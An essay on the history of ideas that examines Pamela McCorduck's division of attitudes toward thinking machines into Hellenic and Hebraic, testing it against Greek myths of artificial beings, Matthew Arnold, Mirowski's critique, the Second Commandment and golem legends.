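# McCorduck's Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes toward thinking machines

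## What McCorduck claimed

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was a British-born American writer and one of the first historians of artificial intelligence (AI). She first encountered the field in 1960, as a student at Berkeley, when two early AI researchers needed someone to type a textbook manuscript. She later taught English at Carnegie Mellon University, where Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, worked. Her interviews with most of the field's founders during the 1970s led to *Machines Who Think* (1979), which a second publisher reissued in 2004 with a 30,000-word afterword.

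McCorduck began her history of AI with Greek myth and the Hebrew Bible, and she sorted reactions to thinking machines into two attitudes, Hellenic and Hebraic. The Hellenic attitude is curiosity about artificial minds and comfort with the idea of them. The Hebraic attitude is the view that making such minds is fraudulent, wicked or blasphemous. The names stand for attitudes, not for peoples or religions, and McCorduck herself pointed to devout Jews who did not share the Hebraic attitude.

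She described the pair several times over four decades, and what she meant by it changed along the way.

### The talk of 1977

McCorduck made the earliest of these statements before the book, in August 1977, at the fifth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *5th IJCAI 1977*, lists her on a panel called "History of Artificial Intelligence" with Marvin Minsky, Oliver Selfridge and Herbert Simon, at pages 951–954 of the proceedings. All three men had taken part in the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name.

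McCorduck claimed that the old dream of thinking machines became a science in the 1950s because the computer was the best medium anyone had yet found for it. She cited Homer's golden attendants, who have minds and speech, as evidence of the dream's age, and the Second Commandment, the biblical ban on making and worshipping graven images, as evidence that opposition to it was also old. She described the Hellenic attitude as "curious, enthusiastic" and generally at ease with AI, and the Hebraic attitude as the view that the idea is "fraudulent, wicked, and even blasphemous."

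"Fraudulent", "wicked" and "blasphemous" are different accusations. To call AI fraudulent is to make a factual claim, that the machines do not really think and their makers are fooling people. An atheist can call it wicked. Only someone who believes in a god, or who is borrowing a believer's language, can call it blasphemous, since the offence is taking over a divine power. McCorduck spent nearly all her time on blasphemy. Oddly, she introduced it before she got to Moses, using a Greek word in a comment on a Greek poem. Discussing Homer's line that the attendants learned their skills from the gods, she remarked that for humans to animate the inanimate is hubris, and that no opponent of AI had failed to be shocked by it.

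McCorduck hedged the contrast heavily. She called it "an arbitrary distinction" when it came to actually doing AI, because devout Jews and Christians, past and present, had been untroubled by the idea. Her main example was Ramon Lull, a thirteenth-century Spanish mystic who set out to convert Muslims and came home impressed by an Arabic thinking machine, the zairja. Lull designed his own version, the Ars Magna, to apply reason to every subject, and McCorduck was struck that he took it for granted that thought could be mechanized. She also told the tale that the theologian Albertus Magnus owned a talking head, which his pupil Thomas Aquinas burned after the master's death, though she noted that Albertus outlived Aquinas by about six years. She also mentioned Rabbi Loew of Prague, the legendary maker of a golem, a figure of earth brought to life by holy names. Several AI scientists claimed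 descent from Loew.

Every religious figure in that list except Aquinas made or owned an artificial mind. So in McCorduck's own examples, belonging to a biblical religion does not predict the Hebraic attitude.

She also declined, at least formally, to say which attitude was better. She said one could call the Hellenic attitude positive, progressive or irresponsible, and the Hebraic one negative, backward or responsible, depending on one's inclination. She called the division "merely a convenient way of illustrating" that the two had "coexisted with equal duration and intensity." Despite the modest wording, this is a claim about nearly three thousand years of history, and she gave no measure of intensity that could support it. She then remarked that in imaginative literature the Hebraic attitude "seems usually to have prevailed," which counts against the claim.

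### From blasphemy to catastrophe

"Brass for Brain", the opening chapter of the 1979 book, surveys real and literary attempts to create artificial intelligences before the twentieth century. According to the summary in McCorduck's table of contents, the chapter argues that modern AI is "only the latest, though the most successful, instance of a long Western tradition." This was the book's thesis, and it is half of the continuity claim, the claim that modern AI and modern reactions to it both continue ancient traditions. The other half, about reactions, rests on the two attitudes that, as McCorduck later recalled, the book calls Hellenic and Hebraic.

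McCorduck did not always use the Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes when she told the ancient history of thinking machines. "Artificial Intelligence: An Aperçu", her 1988 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, goes from Homer to a Chinese tale of King Mu's robot, then to Arab alchemy, the brazen heads and Lull, without mentioning the Second Commandment or a Hebraic attitude. She wrote instead that an "easygoing, inclusive world view" in Shinto and Buddhism had spared the Japanese from arguing over whether AI is real or fake. This explanation attributes the argument to the West as a whole and does not single out the Hebrew tradition. If she had believed that the Hellenic and Hebraic pair was the key to the subject, she would hardly have left it out, which is some reason to believe her when she called it a convenience.

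McCorduck returned to the two attitudes when the new edition came out. In a list of questions and answers on her website, McCorduck (2004) defined the Hellenic point of view as "meaning out of Greece, and generally welcoming the idea of thinking machines," and the Hebraic one as finding the whole idea "wicked, even blasphemous." She no longer mentioned fraud in the definition. She also left out her earlier caveats about arbitrariness and untroubled believers, and stated only that both attitudes "are very much alive today."

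Another answer in the same list concerns Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had called for a halt to AI and some other kinds of research because he feared the consequences. McCorduck agreed that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible" and that the risks were real, but concluded that the possible benefits made the chance worth taking. She did not call Joy Hebraic. In 2004, then, she distinguished expecting harm from AI, which she took seriously, from condemning it, which she rejected.

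Near the end of her 2019 memoir, in a passage that the Computer History Museum reprinted as *The Future* (2020), McCorduck described two customary views of AI, "a catastrophe or a welcome blessing," and identified them with what she had called "the Hebraic and the Hellenistic views." ("Hellenistic" properly refers to the centuries after Alexander the Great, but nothing suggests that she meant a different attitude by it than by "Hellenic.") She still traced the Hebraic view to the Second Commandment, and she linked the commandment to catastrophe through people's fear that their ambition is illicit and will bring down divine wrath.

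That link between blasphemy and catastrophe holds only for people who see disaster as a punishment. A believer may hold that building a mind is a sin even if the machine is harmless and useful. An atheist may see nothing impious in building one and still expect it to escape human control. Evidence about how the machines behave can make a forecast of catastrophe more or less likely, but no safety test could overturn the judgment that building them is blasphemous. An engineer worried about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, would count as Hebraic under the 2019 wording but not under the 1977 definition.

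The looser meaning of "Hebraic," which includes worry about outcomes, was already present in the examples in McCorduck's 1977 talk, though not in her definition. Right after saying that the Hebraic attitude prevailed in literature, she described later writers as mostly pessimistic about humanity's future alongside machines that are "smarter, faster, and immune to human frailties." She was unsure where to put the last of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which a paternal machine intelligence runs things for people's own good and makes them like it.

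McCorduck's own sympathies were clearly Hellenic. In the opening chapter of her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalled watching a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, try an early conversational program called Doctor at Stanford in 1965. Yershov knew that he was typing to a computer, yet within a few lines he was confiding his worries about his wife and children. To McCorduck it felt like a meeting between two minds, one of them a machine's. "I never thought it was wicked," she wrote. She placed the early AI researchers "firmly in the Hellenistic tradition," said that they regarded more intelligence as something like more virtue, and counted herself on their side. In 1984 a Christianity Today review, *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?*, called her AI's "head cheerleader." Yet in the memoir she also listed election interference by software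 and mass surveillance among AI's present harms, and acknowledged that machines might subjugate or destroy humanity, though she thought both outcomes remote. A person can evidently be Hellenic in her sense and still think a catastrophe possible, so "catastrophe" is a poor name for the opposite view.

### Four claims in one contrast

McCorduck's statements run together several claims that call for different kinds of evidence.

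1. Two attitudes toward artificial minds exist, one at ease with the idea and one that condemns it. This is a description, and a few clear cases of each are enough to support it. It does not require that everyone hold one or the other.
2. The attitudes come from Greek and Hebrew sources. For this the texts must actually express them, and there must be some path from the texts to later opinion. A modern critic who sounds like Exodus may never have had Exodus in mind.
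3. The attitudes have persisted with equal duration and intensity. This is a claim about quantities, and it could fail even if both attitudes are ancient.
4. The attitudes explain why people welcome or reject AI. For this it is not enough to label a person's reaction. The inherited attitude has to be part of the reason for it.

McCorduck was not equally committed to these three claims. She clearly believed the first, and told her 1977 audience that nearly everyone in the field had met the opponents in person. She grew firmer about the second over time. Her earlier wording, "I like to think of these two attitudes as", gave way to "meaning out of Greece" in 2004, and in 2019 she described the Hebraic tradition as "encoded in the Second Commandment." She stated the third outright in 1977 but did not press it, apart from saying in 2004 that both attitudes were alive.

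McCorduck never stated the fourth claim as a thesis, though she came close when she remarked that no opponent of AI had failed to be shocked at the blasphemy. Taken literally, the remark cannot be right, because someone can doubt that a machine can think without relying on the Second Commandment. She supplied a counterexample herself toward the end of the talk, when she admitted that she had neglected those who thought AI impossible, undesirable or not worth the effort, and named the mathematician John von Neumann among the skeptics.

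### Matthew Arnold's pair

The English poet and critic Matthew Arnold had used similar labels for rival forces in Western life in "Hebraism and Hellenism", a chapter of *Culture and Anarchy* (1869). He thought Hellenism was governed by "spontaneity of consciousness", meaning the free play of the mind and the effort to see things as they are. Hebraism was governed by "strictness of conscience", which involved right conduct, obedience and a sharp sense of sin. Arnold held that both aimed at human perfection and that each needed the other, but he thought the England of his day, with its Puritan inheritance, had far too much Hebraism and needed more Hellenism.

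Like Arnold, McCorduck associated the Greek side with curiosity and the Hebrew side with prohibition, and she preferred the Greek. But she did not cite him in the 1977 talk, whose five references are to Asimov's stories and to works on robots, puppets and the history of computing. She had two degrees in English literature and may well have known Arnold's chapter, but that is a guess. The pairing of Athens with Jerusalem was common enough that she could have picked it up elsewhere.

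The two pairs also divide people differently. Arnold's concerns how to live, not whether anyone should build a mind. A programmer who welcomes thinking machines and works by strict rules of duty is Hebraic for Arnold and Hellenic for McCorduck. She came closest to his meaning in an aside, which she did not develop, that "responsible" might describe the Hebraic attitude and "irresponsible" the Hellenic, since that contrast is between conscience and free inquiry.

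### Mirowski's objection

The most serious criticism of McCorduck's history concerns the other half of the continuity claim, that AI itself descends from an ancient dream. Philip Mirowski, an economist and historian of science at the University of Notre Dame, made it in a 2003 retrospective review of the 1979 book for *AI Magazine*. He quoted McCorduck's statement that AI did not begin as a search for solutions to practical problems, and argued that to a large extent it had.

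Mirowski traces AI to an origin that had been left out: operations research, the use of mathematics to improve military and business decisions, which developed around the Second World War. By the mid-1950s its practitioners risked becoming routine specialists, like accountants. Newell and Simon wanted to address the ill-defined problems that generals and chief executives face, so they needed programs that could imitate judgment. Mirowski thought this origin explained several things that an age-old dream does not: why AI found early homes in business schools, why the US Defense Department's research agency paid for so much of it between 1962 and 1975, why early programs searched through possible moves with methods so much like those of game theory, and why the RAND Corporation, a military research institute with many programmers, mattered so much.

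His best evidence came from McCorduck's own files. J. C. Shaw, who wrote the early theorem-proving program Logic Theorist with Newell and Simon, told her in June 1975 that he had seen AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research," not as the threat familiar from science fiction. She did not use the remark in the book. Simon also wrote in 1987 that the history of AI goes back almost to the beginnings of operations research.

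Mirowski showed that McCorduck passed over testimony that pointed to a more practical origin than the ancient dream of thinking machines. This testimony is strong evidence about the group around Simon and weaker evidence about everyone else. McCorduck's 1977 talk includes Alan Turing, whose work on machine intelligence was for the most part a serious hobby, and Konrad Zuse, who worked in wartime Berlin, cut off from American research, and was wondering by 1943 whether his computer could play a master at chess. The Rockefeller Foundation, not the military, provided the $7,500 for the Dartmouth meeting. Still, these facts don't show that the ancient dream was a cause, because Zuse and Turing could have become fascinated by thinking machines without any help from Homer. McCorduck herself also credited the computer and the new science of information.

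The two attitudes do not depend on that story being true, because people can welcome or condemn a machine without knowing who paid for it or why. McCorduck's talk gives the example of Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer who became known for a program that played chess. The publicity horrified the company, which feared that the idea of intelligent machines would frighten customers away from buying computers. Whether the roots of AI lay in myth or in logistics, the public feared such machines, or at least IBM believed it did.

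The objection counts more against using the pair as an explanation. Shaw was at ease with artificial intelligence, so his attitude was Hellenic by McCorduck's definition. But he said this was because he wanted to solve problems that operations research could not, and someone could want that without having inherited anything from the Greeks.

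## Do the Greek sources welcome artificial beings?

McCorduck's best Greek evidence comes from Book 18 of the *Iliad*. The sea goddess Thetis visits Hephaestus, the lame god of fire and metalwork, to ask for new armour for her son Achilles. Hephaestus's workshop contains several things that move by themselves, and their powers differ.

In Homer, Hephaestus is making twenty tripods, or three-legged cauldrons, with golden wheels. In the translation at Perseus, an online library of classical texts, they can enter the gathering of the gods "of themselves" at his wish and then return to his house. They only move and respond to a wish. In 2004 McCorduck fairly described them as "just machines," but she also had them serving food and wine at banquets. The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them* likewise makes them butlers who bring the gods nectar and ambrosia, though Homer mentions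 neither job.

The golden attendants, who look like living girls and support Hephaestus as he walks, have understanding in their hearts, speech and strength, and they know handiwork "by gift of the immortal gods" (lines 410–423, reprinted by Seba.Health as *The Iliad 18.410–423*). Homer shows no unease about them, and the poem moves on to the armour. This passage supports the Hellenic attitude better than any other Greek text.

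In Book 1 of the *Politics* (1253b), Aristotle imagined tools that could do their own work, either on command or by perceiving in advance what was needed. His examples were Hephaestus's tripods and the statues of Daedalus, the legendary craftsman. If shuttles wove by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. He gave these tools obedience and perhaps some perception, but not speech or understanding. He was explaining that a household has slaves because tools do not work by themselves and someone has to use them. He was comfortable with the idea of self-working tools, but he was not predicting or recommending them.

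Both passages are about servants. Homer and Aristotle are comfortable with artificial beings in the way that an owner is comfortable with useful property.

### Pandora, Talos and the runaway statues

Hesiod, a poet of roughly Homer's time, tells a much darker story in *Works and Days*. Prometheus, one of the older gods called Titans, steals fire for humans, and Zeus is so furious that he orders the other gods to make a woman as a punishment. Hephaestus mixes earth with water and gives her a voice and strength. Athena teaches her to weave, and Hermes adds a shameless mind and a thief's character. Prometheus has warned his brother Epimetheus never to accept a gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus takes her anyway. She opens a jar, and toil and disease escape into the world.

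Pandora has almost exactly the same abilities as the golden attendants. The two poets use the same Greek words for mind (*noos*), voice (*audē*) and strength (*sthenos*), and in both poems the made women learn their skills from the gods. Hephaestus made the attendants to help himself, but he made Pandora on Zeus's orders to ruin someone else.

Talos, the bronze giant who guards Crete, is strong and can move and spot ships, but he does not speak in the best-known version of his story, the *Argonautica* of Apollonius of Rhodes, from the third century BC. He throws rocks at strangers or, in a nastier version that Prospect retells, heats himself red-hot and clasps them to his chest. In Apollonius, the sorceress Medea bewitches him so that he grazes his ankle on a rock, and the fluid that keeps him alive runs out. The Economist suggests reading the story as a warning against giving the power to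 kill to machines that cannot make moral judgments. That is a reasonable modern use of the story, but Talos does his job as a guard, and for the Cretans he is a success until Medea arrives.

It is also unclear whether Talos is artificial. Apollonius calls him the last survivor of a race of bronze men. Other ancient writers say Hephaestus made him. The *Library*, a handbook of myths attributed to Apollodorus, records both accounts.

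The punishment of Prometheus is weaker evidence of Greek hostility to artificial beings than it looks. In Hesiod, Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver for stealing fire and cheating the gods over a sacrifice. Later writers, including Ovid, had Prometheus shape the first humans out of clay, but the gods do not punish him for that.

In Plato's *Meno* (97d–98a), Socrates compares true opinions to Daedalus's statues, which run away unless someone ties them down. An untied statue is worth little, he says, like a runaway slave. True opinions are useful while they stay, but they wander off until reasoning about causes ties them down and makes them knowledge. The statues have only the ability to move. Socrates is worried about losing something valuable, and he does not suggest that making the statues was wrong or that they might hurt anyone.

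### Are such beings safe only for gods?

One explanation for this mixture is that gods make artificial beings safely, while mortals who make or receive them suffer. *The Idea Incarnate*, an essay in the technology journal *The New Atlantis*, draws a similar contrast between Athena, who springs armed from Zeus's head but comes in peace, and Victor Frankenstein's creature, who declares war on his maker.

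| Made thing | Maker | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden attendants (*Iliad* 18) | Hephaestus | Hephaestus | They help him walk |
| Pandora (*Works and Days*) | Hephaestus and other gods | Epimetheus | Toil and disease for humankind |
| Talos (in some versions) | Hephaestus | King Minos of Crete | He guards the island until Medea comes |
| Gold and silver dogs (*Odyssey* 7) | Hephaestus | King Alcinous | They guard the palace |
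| Self-steering ships (*Odyssey* 8 and 13) | Not stated | Alcinous's people | Safe voyages, until Poseidon turns one ship to stone |
| Walking statues (*Meno*) | Daedalus | Any buyer | They run away unless tied |
| Ivory woman (*Metamorphoses* 10) | Pygmalion; Venus gives her life | Pygmalion | A happy marriage and a child |

The rule fits the attendants and Pandora, and in a mild way the statues, but not the other four. Alcinous, a mortal, receives artificial guard dogs from a god, and nothing bad comes of it. His people's ships have no helmsmen and know the minds of men and the way to every city. Homer does give the ships rowers, though The Economist calls them crewless. Poseidon eventually punishes Alcinous's people, but for taking his enemy Odysseus home, not for owning the ships.

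Pygmalion is the clearest exception. *Digital People* (Perkowitz, 2004) presents the tale as an ancient Greek vision of matter coming alive, though the best-known version is by the Roman poet Ovid. Pygmalion carves an ivory woman and falls in love with her. At a festival he prays to Venus for a wife like the statue, not daring to ask for the statue itself. Venus understands and brings it to life. Pygmalion's modesty might help explain why the story ends well, but Venus's involvement alone does not, because the god Hephaestus made Pandora and she still brought harm.

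The purpose a being is made for predicts the outcome better. None of the beings that Hephaestus makes disobeys him, and Pandora causes misery because Zeus wants her to. On this reading, a sensible Greek would ask who sent an artificial being and what they want, which is roughly what Prometheus told his brother. The only real escape from control is by Daedalus's statues, which do nothing worse than wander off.

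### Mayor's robots and Rubin's objection

Adrienne Mayor, a historian of science at Stanford, collected most of these stories in *Gods and Robots* (2018). In a 2019 piece for the website Rorotoko, also titled *Gods and Robots*, she argued that many of the myths imagine "bio-techne," or life through craft, against scholars who assume that every animated being in myth was inert matter that gods or magic brought to life. *Acts of Creation*, a favourable review in the Washington Examiner, explains that by her criteria a mythical robot is mechanical and deliberately designed.

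Mayor's physical evidence for this includes pottery that shows Talos and Pandora being made by methods that resemble those of real ancient sculptors and metalworkers. According to Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, she also connects Talos's weak ankle with medical texts that recommended bloodletting from a thick vein there. The Greeks also built automata, things that move by themselves. In the third century BC, Ptolemy II of Egypt paraded a seated statue twelve feet high that used cams, weights and gears to stand up, pour out milk and sit down again. Later, Heron of Alexandria built a miniature theatre whose scenes changed by themselves, and he advised making such devices small so that nobody would suspect a person was inside.

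This is good evidence that Greeks could imagine a lifelike being as a product of craft, but weaker evidence about particular myths. Homer describes no mechanism inside the golden attendants and credits their skills to the gods. Mayor does not portray the Greeks as enthusiasts, either. She wrote for Rorotoko that the myths "warn of the consequences of creating artificial life," and she takes Pandora as a warning about life that is "made, not born."

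In *The Ancients' Tech Anxiety*, a review of Mayor's book, Duquesne University political scientist Charles Rubin (2019) admired the collection but thought the whole approach missed what mattered. He complained that the book mostly finds ancient parallels to modern inventions. His example is a joke Mayor borrows, that the self-opening gates of Olympus anticipated the garage door by thirty centuries. The New Atlantis gave the online review a blunter subtitle, "On the shallowness of reading mythology as sci-fi."

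Rubin argued that people may have dreamed of artificial life for a very long time, but not always for the same reasons. He doubted Mayor's claim that the myths, like modern stories, alternate between technological nightmares and grand dreams of the future, because the myths contain no idea of progress and no vision of worldwide ruin. He also noticed that the inventions in her material often belong to tyrants, who have strong desires and many enemies, a pattern she had hardly pursued. Daedalus builds a hollow cow so that Queen Pasiphae can mate with a bull, then a labyrinth to hold the monster she gives birth to, and finally wings to escape from Crete, though his son dies during the escape.

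The objection does not refute Mayor's narrower claim, because the pottery and the working automata are evidence for it whatever lesson one draws from them. The objection is stronger against the continuity claim. The US military did name a guided missile after Talos, but a likeness between the two cannot show that the Greeks felt about Talos the way people now feel about missiles.

### Hubris on the wrong side

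McCorduck explained the fear of creating as gods do in terms of hubris, yet she assigned that fear to the Hebraic side. Her 2019 phrase for it, "our overweening, illicit ambition," is close to a dictionary definition of hubris in modern English. She then conceded, in an aside about the Hellenic view, that the Olympians had problems too.

The Greek word *hubris* was narrower than McCorduck's use of it in some ways and broader in others. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines it as shaming another person for the pleasure of it, and Athenians could prosecute someone for it even when no god was involved. But Greek writers also used the word for people who set themselves up as rivals to the gods. In the *Library*, King Salmoneus claims to be Zeus, dragging bronze kettles behind his chariot to make thunder and throwing torches at the sky for lightning. Zeus kills him with a real thunderbolt. Pindar tells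 how Zeus killed the healer Asclepius for bringing a dead man back to life, which is about as close as Greek myth comes to punishing someone for giving life to something lifeless.

Greeks could learn from these stories, without Exodus, that a mortal who takes over a god's powers can expect to die for it. But neither man made an artificial mind, so the stories do not show that Greeks thought making one was blasphemous.

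### Frankenstein

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is hard to fit into McCorduck's scheme. In her 1977 talk, McCorduck offered Victor Frankenstein as an example of the Hebraic attitude prevailing in literature, because he learned "to his chagrin" what making an artificial intelligence leads to. But she added that the real story was more complicated. One complication is the subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, which refers to a figure from Greek myth who was punished for his offense.

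The plot does not fit a simple tale of blasphemy either. Perkowitz points out that Victor brings the creature to life by a scientific process, without holy words or divine help, and that the creature is not destructive at first. It turns to murder after Victor flees it in disgust and other people reject it. "Misery made me a fiend," it tells him. A reader could conclude that Victor's crime was making the creature or abandoning it, and only the first conclusion is Hebraic in McCorduck's sense. Victor warns against the pursuit of knowledge, but Nordmann, in *Victor Frankenstein's Technoscientific Dream of Reason*, cautions that the lesson is not quite what people often take it to be, and notes that this "modern Prometheus" is not very modern by inclination. Victor's first enthusiasm was for the magic of Albertus Magnus, one of McCorduck's untroubled Christians.

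The book also has a biblical side. Its title page quotes Milton's Adam complaining that he never asked God to make him. But this complaint against a maker has little to do with the ban on graven images.

Forty-two years after the talk, McCorduck closed her memoir with Victor's words. Dying on a ship stuck in the Arctic ice, he tells the frightened crew that their voyage is glorious because it is "full of dangers and terror." McCorduck had kept a line from the speech above her desk for years to encourage her writing, and she now offered it as a motto for getting the best from AI while curbing its dangers. She conceded the irony of quoting Victor, who had repudiated his own creation. She doesn't mention the further irony that the captain agrees to turn back and that Victor, in his last moments, advises him to "avoid ambition." Victor then wonders why he is saying so, since "another may succeed."

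McCorduck took a Hebraic warning from *Frankenstein* in 1977 and a Hellenic rallying cry from it in 2019, and both are in the book. Her labels work for single speeches or for one reader's response, but not for the novel as a whole.

### How much of the label survives

The Greek texts support roughly half of what McCorduck meant by Hellenic. Greek writers were curious about artificial beings, gave some of them minds and speech, and do not seem to have thought that making one was wrong in itself. No god punishes anyone for it in the stories in the table. This differs from the attitude she called Hebraic.

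The Greek texts do not show a general ease with artificial beings or a welcome for them. The people at ease are mostly the owners, and the story of Pandora, a manufactured woman who brings harm, is as old as that of Hephaestus's golden attendants and at least as famous. The fear of godlike ambition is also Greek as well as Hebraic, since Zeus kills people for it. Rubin points to a better description of the Greek attitude in a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, which calls man the most "wonderful" of the world's many wonders, using the word *deinos*, which also means "terrible."

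## Do the Jewish sources forbid them?

McCorduck traced the Hebraic attitude to a single biblical text, the Second Commandment. That text is a plausible source for the charge of blasphemy, but the other two charges in her definition need other sources. The charge that artificial beings are a fraud is closer to the Bible's jokes about idols. Evidence for the charge of wickedness would come from what Jewish writers thought of people who made artificial men, and most of that concerns the golem.

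### What the Second Commandment forbids

Exodus 20:4–5 tells the Israelites not to make a carved image or a likeness of anything in the sky, on the earth or in the water, and not to bow down to them or serve them. In the Jewish numbering, the commandment starts one verse earlier, with the ban on having other gods. Carl Ehrlich explains in *Make yourself no graven image* that Jewish tradition therefore treats images and foreign gods as one subject, idolatry, which means giving a made thing the worship or trust owed to God. Taken alone, the ban on making images would rule out even a painting of a fish.

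The biblical writers approve of many images. God orders Moses to make a bronze serpent to cure snakebite, and King Hezekiah destroys it only centuries later, when people are burning incense to it. Solomon's Temple has lions, cherubs and a basin resting on twelve oxen. The biblical writers attack Solomon for building shrines to his wives' gods, but not for the decoration. God gives the craftsman Bezalel a "divine spirit of skill" to make the Ark of the Covenant. McCorduck noticed the Ark and joked that the Lawgiver "promptly violates that very commandment," but she still thought the message was clear: people who dabble in such things trespass on the territory of gods. But if God commissions statues, making one can hardly be a trespass in itself.

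The rabbis of the Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and debate from late antiquity, narrowed the ban on making images. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Idolatry and Statues* (2014) quotes an early ruling that permits all faces "except the face of man," and some medieval authorities prohibited only a complete human figure, with face and body. In a passage reproduced in Sefaria's *Does the Second Commandment Prohibit Representational Art?*, the rabbis decide that a teaching which seems to forbid images of the sun and moon actually forbids worshipping them. Some medieval artists were more cautious and, according to My Jewish Learning's *Ask the Expert*, drew people with the heads of birds to stay within the law.

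Abraham Isaac Kook, a chief rabbi in Palestine in the early twentieth century, explained why such a serious commandment could be so flexible. He thought that making a statue was not comparable to worshipping one, and that the ban on making statues was there to keep people away from worship. In his view, the ban had to be broad when idolatry was a strong temptation, but it can be narrow now.

Another explanation of the rule about the human face comes closer to McCorduck's idea of trespass. In a passage quoted in Sefaria's *Idols or Art*, the rabbi Abaye reads the biblical words "ye shall not make with me" as "ye shall not make Me." Since God made humans in his own image, a copy of a human is too much like a copy of God. But this rule is about appearance, so it would forbid a marble statue of a person but not a thinking machine in a metal cabinet.

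McCorduck's claim that the two attitudes are equally old depends on her dates. She put Homer at about 850 BC and Moses slightly before him. Most classicists now place the *Iliad* in the late eighth or early seventh century BC. The commandments are harder to date, but many biblical scholars think the version in Exodus took its present form under the later kings of Judah or after them. Ehrlich notes that scholars generally connect Deuteronomy's detailed ban on images with King Josiah's reforms in the late seventh century. Before those reforms, Israelites made many figurines and carved seals. So the two texts may be close in age, as McCorduck thought, but both are probably later than she supposed, and Homer's may be older.

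### Mouths that cannot speak

In Psalm 115, the idols of other nations have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see. Isaiah 44, which Renovatio's *Alchemy Mythology and Artificial Intelligence* quotes at length, mocks a carpenter who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to keep warm and bake bread, and kneels to the other half.

Isaiah faults the carpenter for thinking he has made more than a wooden figure. This is nearly the opposite of a charge of blasphemy, because a person who takes over a divine power must have succeeded at something. People who argue that a computer only appears to think are making the same kind of objection as Isaiah, usually without appealing to God. But the psalmist's evidence against idols is that they are silent, which doesn't apply to a machine that answers questions. A critic of such a machine has to explain why its answers are not evidence of thought.

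### Rava's man and the rabbis' calf

The artificial man in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b) also gives himself away by his silence. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," Zeira says, as translated in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), and tells him to return to his dust. The passage then describes two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, who study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, produce a calf, and eat it.

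In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (2013), Charles Rubin, the critic of Mayor's robots, points out that the story of Rava's man takes only twenty-three words in Aramaic. Nobody explains why Rava made him or why Zeira destroyed him. Nobody openly condemns Rava either, which is striking because the surrounding discussion is about forbidden magic. A little later (67b) the Talmud cites the calf again, as an example of magic that the law fully permits.

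Rava supports his claim about the righteous with a verse from Isaiah saying that people's sins separate them from God. He apparently thinks that sin prevents people from creating worlds, not that creating is a sin. Rubin suggests that the man's silence shows either that Rava was not perfectly righteous or that the righteous can do less than he said.

The word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it seems to mean an embryo or an unfinished body. The Talmud does not use it for Rava's man, but medieval mystics applied it to artificial men. They took their method from the *Sefer Yetzirah*, or Book of Creation, a short, obscure work in which God makes the world by combining the letters of the Hebrew alphabet. At the end of the book Abraham imitates him. Moshe Idel, an Israeli scholar of Jewish mysticism who has collected the golem texts more thoroughly than anyone else, notes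 in *Golems and God* that the book presents this technique without any restriction or hint of danger.

Sefaria's *The Golem* includes one set of medieval instructions for making a golem. The student must purify himself, dress in white and study with two or three others, never alone. He takes soil from a mountain where nobody has ever plowed, kneads it with spring water and shapes it into a body. Then he goes through combinations of letters, limb by limb.

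None of this produced a useful servant like the attendants Hephaestus made to help him walk. The medieval mystics wanted to be nearer to God, and Gershom Scholem, the founder of the modern study of Jewish mysticism, thought that their ritual was a way to contemplate God's creative power. In his account, which Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* quotes, the golem turns back into dust almost as soon as it exists.

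### The golem that objects

The clearest Jewish warning against making an artificial man comes from the artificial man himself, in a story Idel dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries. The prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, his son in the legend, study the *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years, and a man appears. On his forehead are the Hebrew words for "The Lord God is truth." He uses a knife to scrape away the first letter of *emet*, "truth," which leaves *met*, "dead."

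When Jeremiah asks why, the golem answers with a parable. In a thirteenth-century version, an architect teaches two men his secrets. They set up on their own, charging six groats for work that he did for a thaler, and soon everyone goes to them. In the same way, the golem says, people who see what Jeremiah and Ben Sira have made will say "there is no God in the world but you." He tells them how to reverse the letters, and when they do, he crumbles to dust. Jeremiah concludes that people should study such things to understand God's power, but not do them.

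The golem's warning about idolatry is unusual because he fears that people will worship the engineers rather than him. He does not accuse his makers of meaning to compete with God. Like Kook's fence, his objection concerns what the public might do next.

Idel thinks the warning came from outside Judaism. Earlier in the same text, a heavenly voice asks Abraham whether he is trying to be God's equal, but only because he is studying the book alone. It tells him to find a companion, and with one he learns how to create a world. God therefore permits what the golem forbids, and Idel takes the contradiction as a sign that someone joined two traditions. He finds a likely source for the warning in the *Nabataean Agriculture*, an Arabic book in which a sorcerer makes a man who cannot speak or think. A king stops the sorcerer from making another, "in order not to corrupt the faith of the masses." The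 Arabic passage resembles the Jewish one but has no parable and no speaking golem, and Idel allows that both texts may share a lost source. If he is right, the best Jewish example of McCorduck's Hebraic attitude came partly from outside Judaism.

A few other writers forbade making a golem outright. A text by the thirteenth-century mystic Abraham Abulafia, or someone close to him, says "it is forbidden to do like the deed of the Creator," immediately after explaining in detail how to make one. In the *Yalkut Reuveni*, a later collection quoted in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Sira makes a golem by himself and Jeremiah rebukes him. Ben Sira asks what he can do, since it already exists, and Jeremiah tells him to run the letters backward.

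Scholars dispute how typical these stories are. Scholem held that anyone who makes a golem is in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam, whether in imitation or in hostility. He read the altered inscription as a declaration, centuries before Nietzsche, that "God is dead." Idel objects that nobody in the parable kills the architect, whose customers only desert him, and that "dead" refers to the golem. He also thinks later writers, including the philosopher Eric Voegelin, drew far too much from two stories that they had found in Scholem and that make up a small part of the golem literature.

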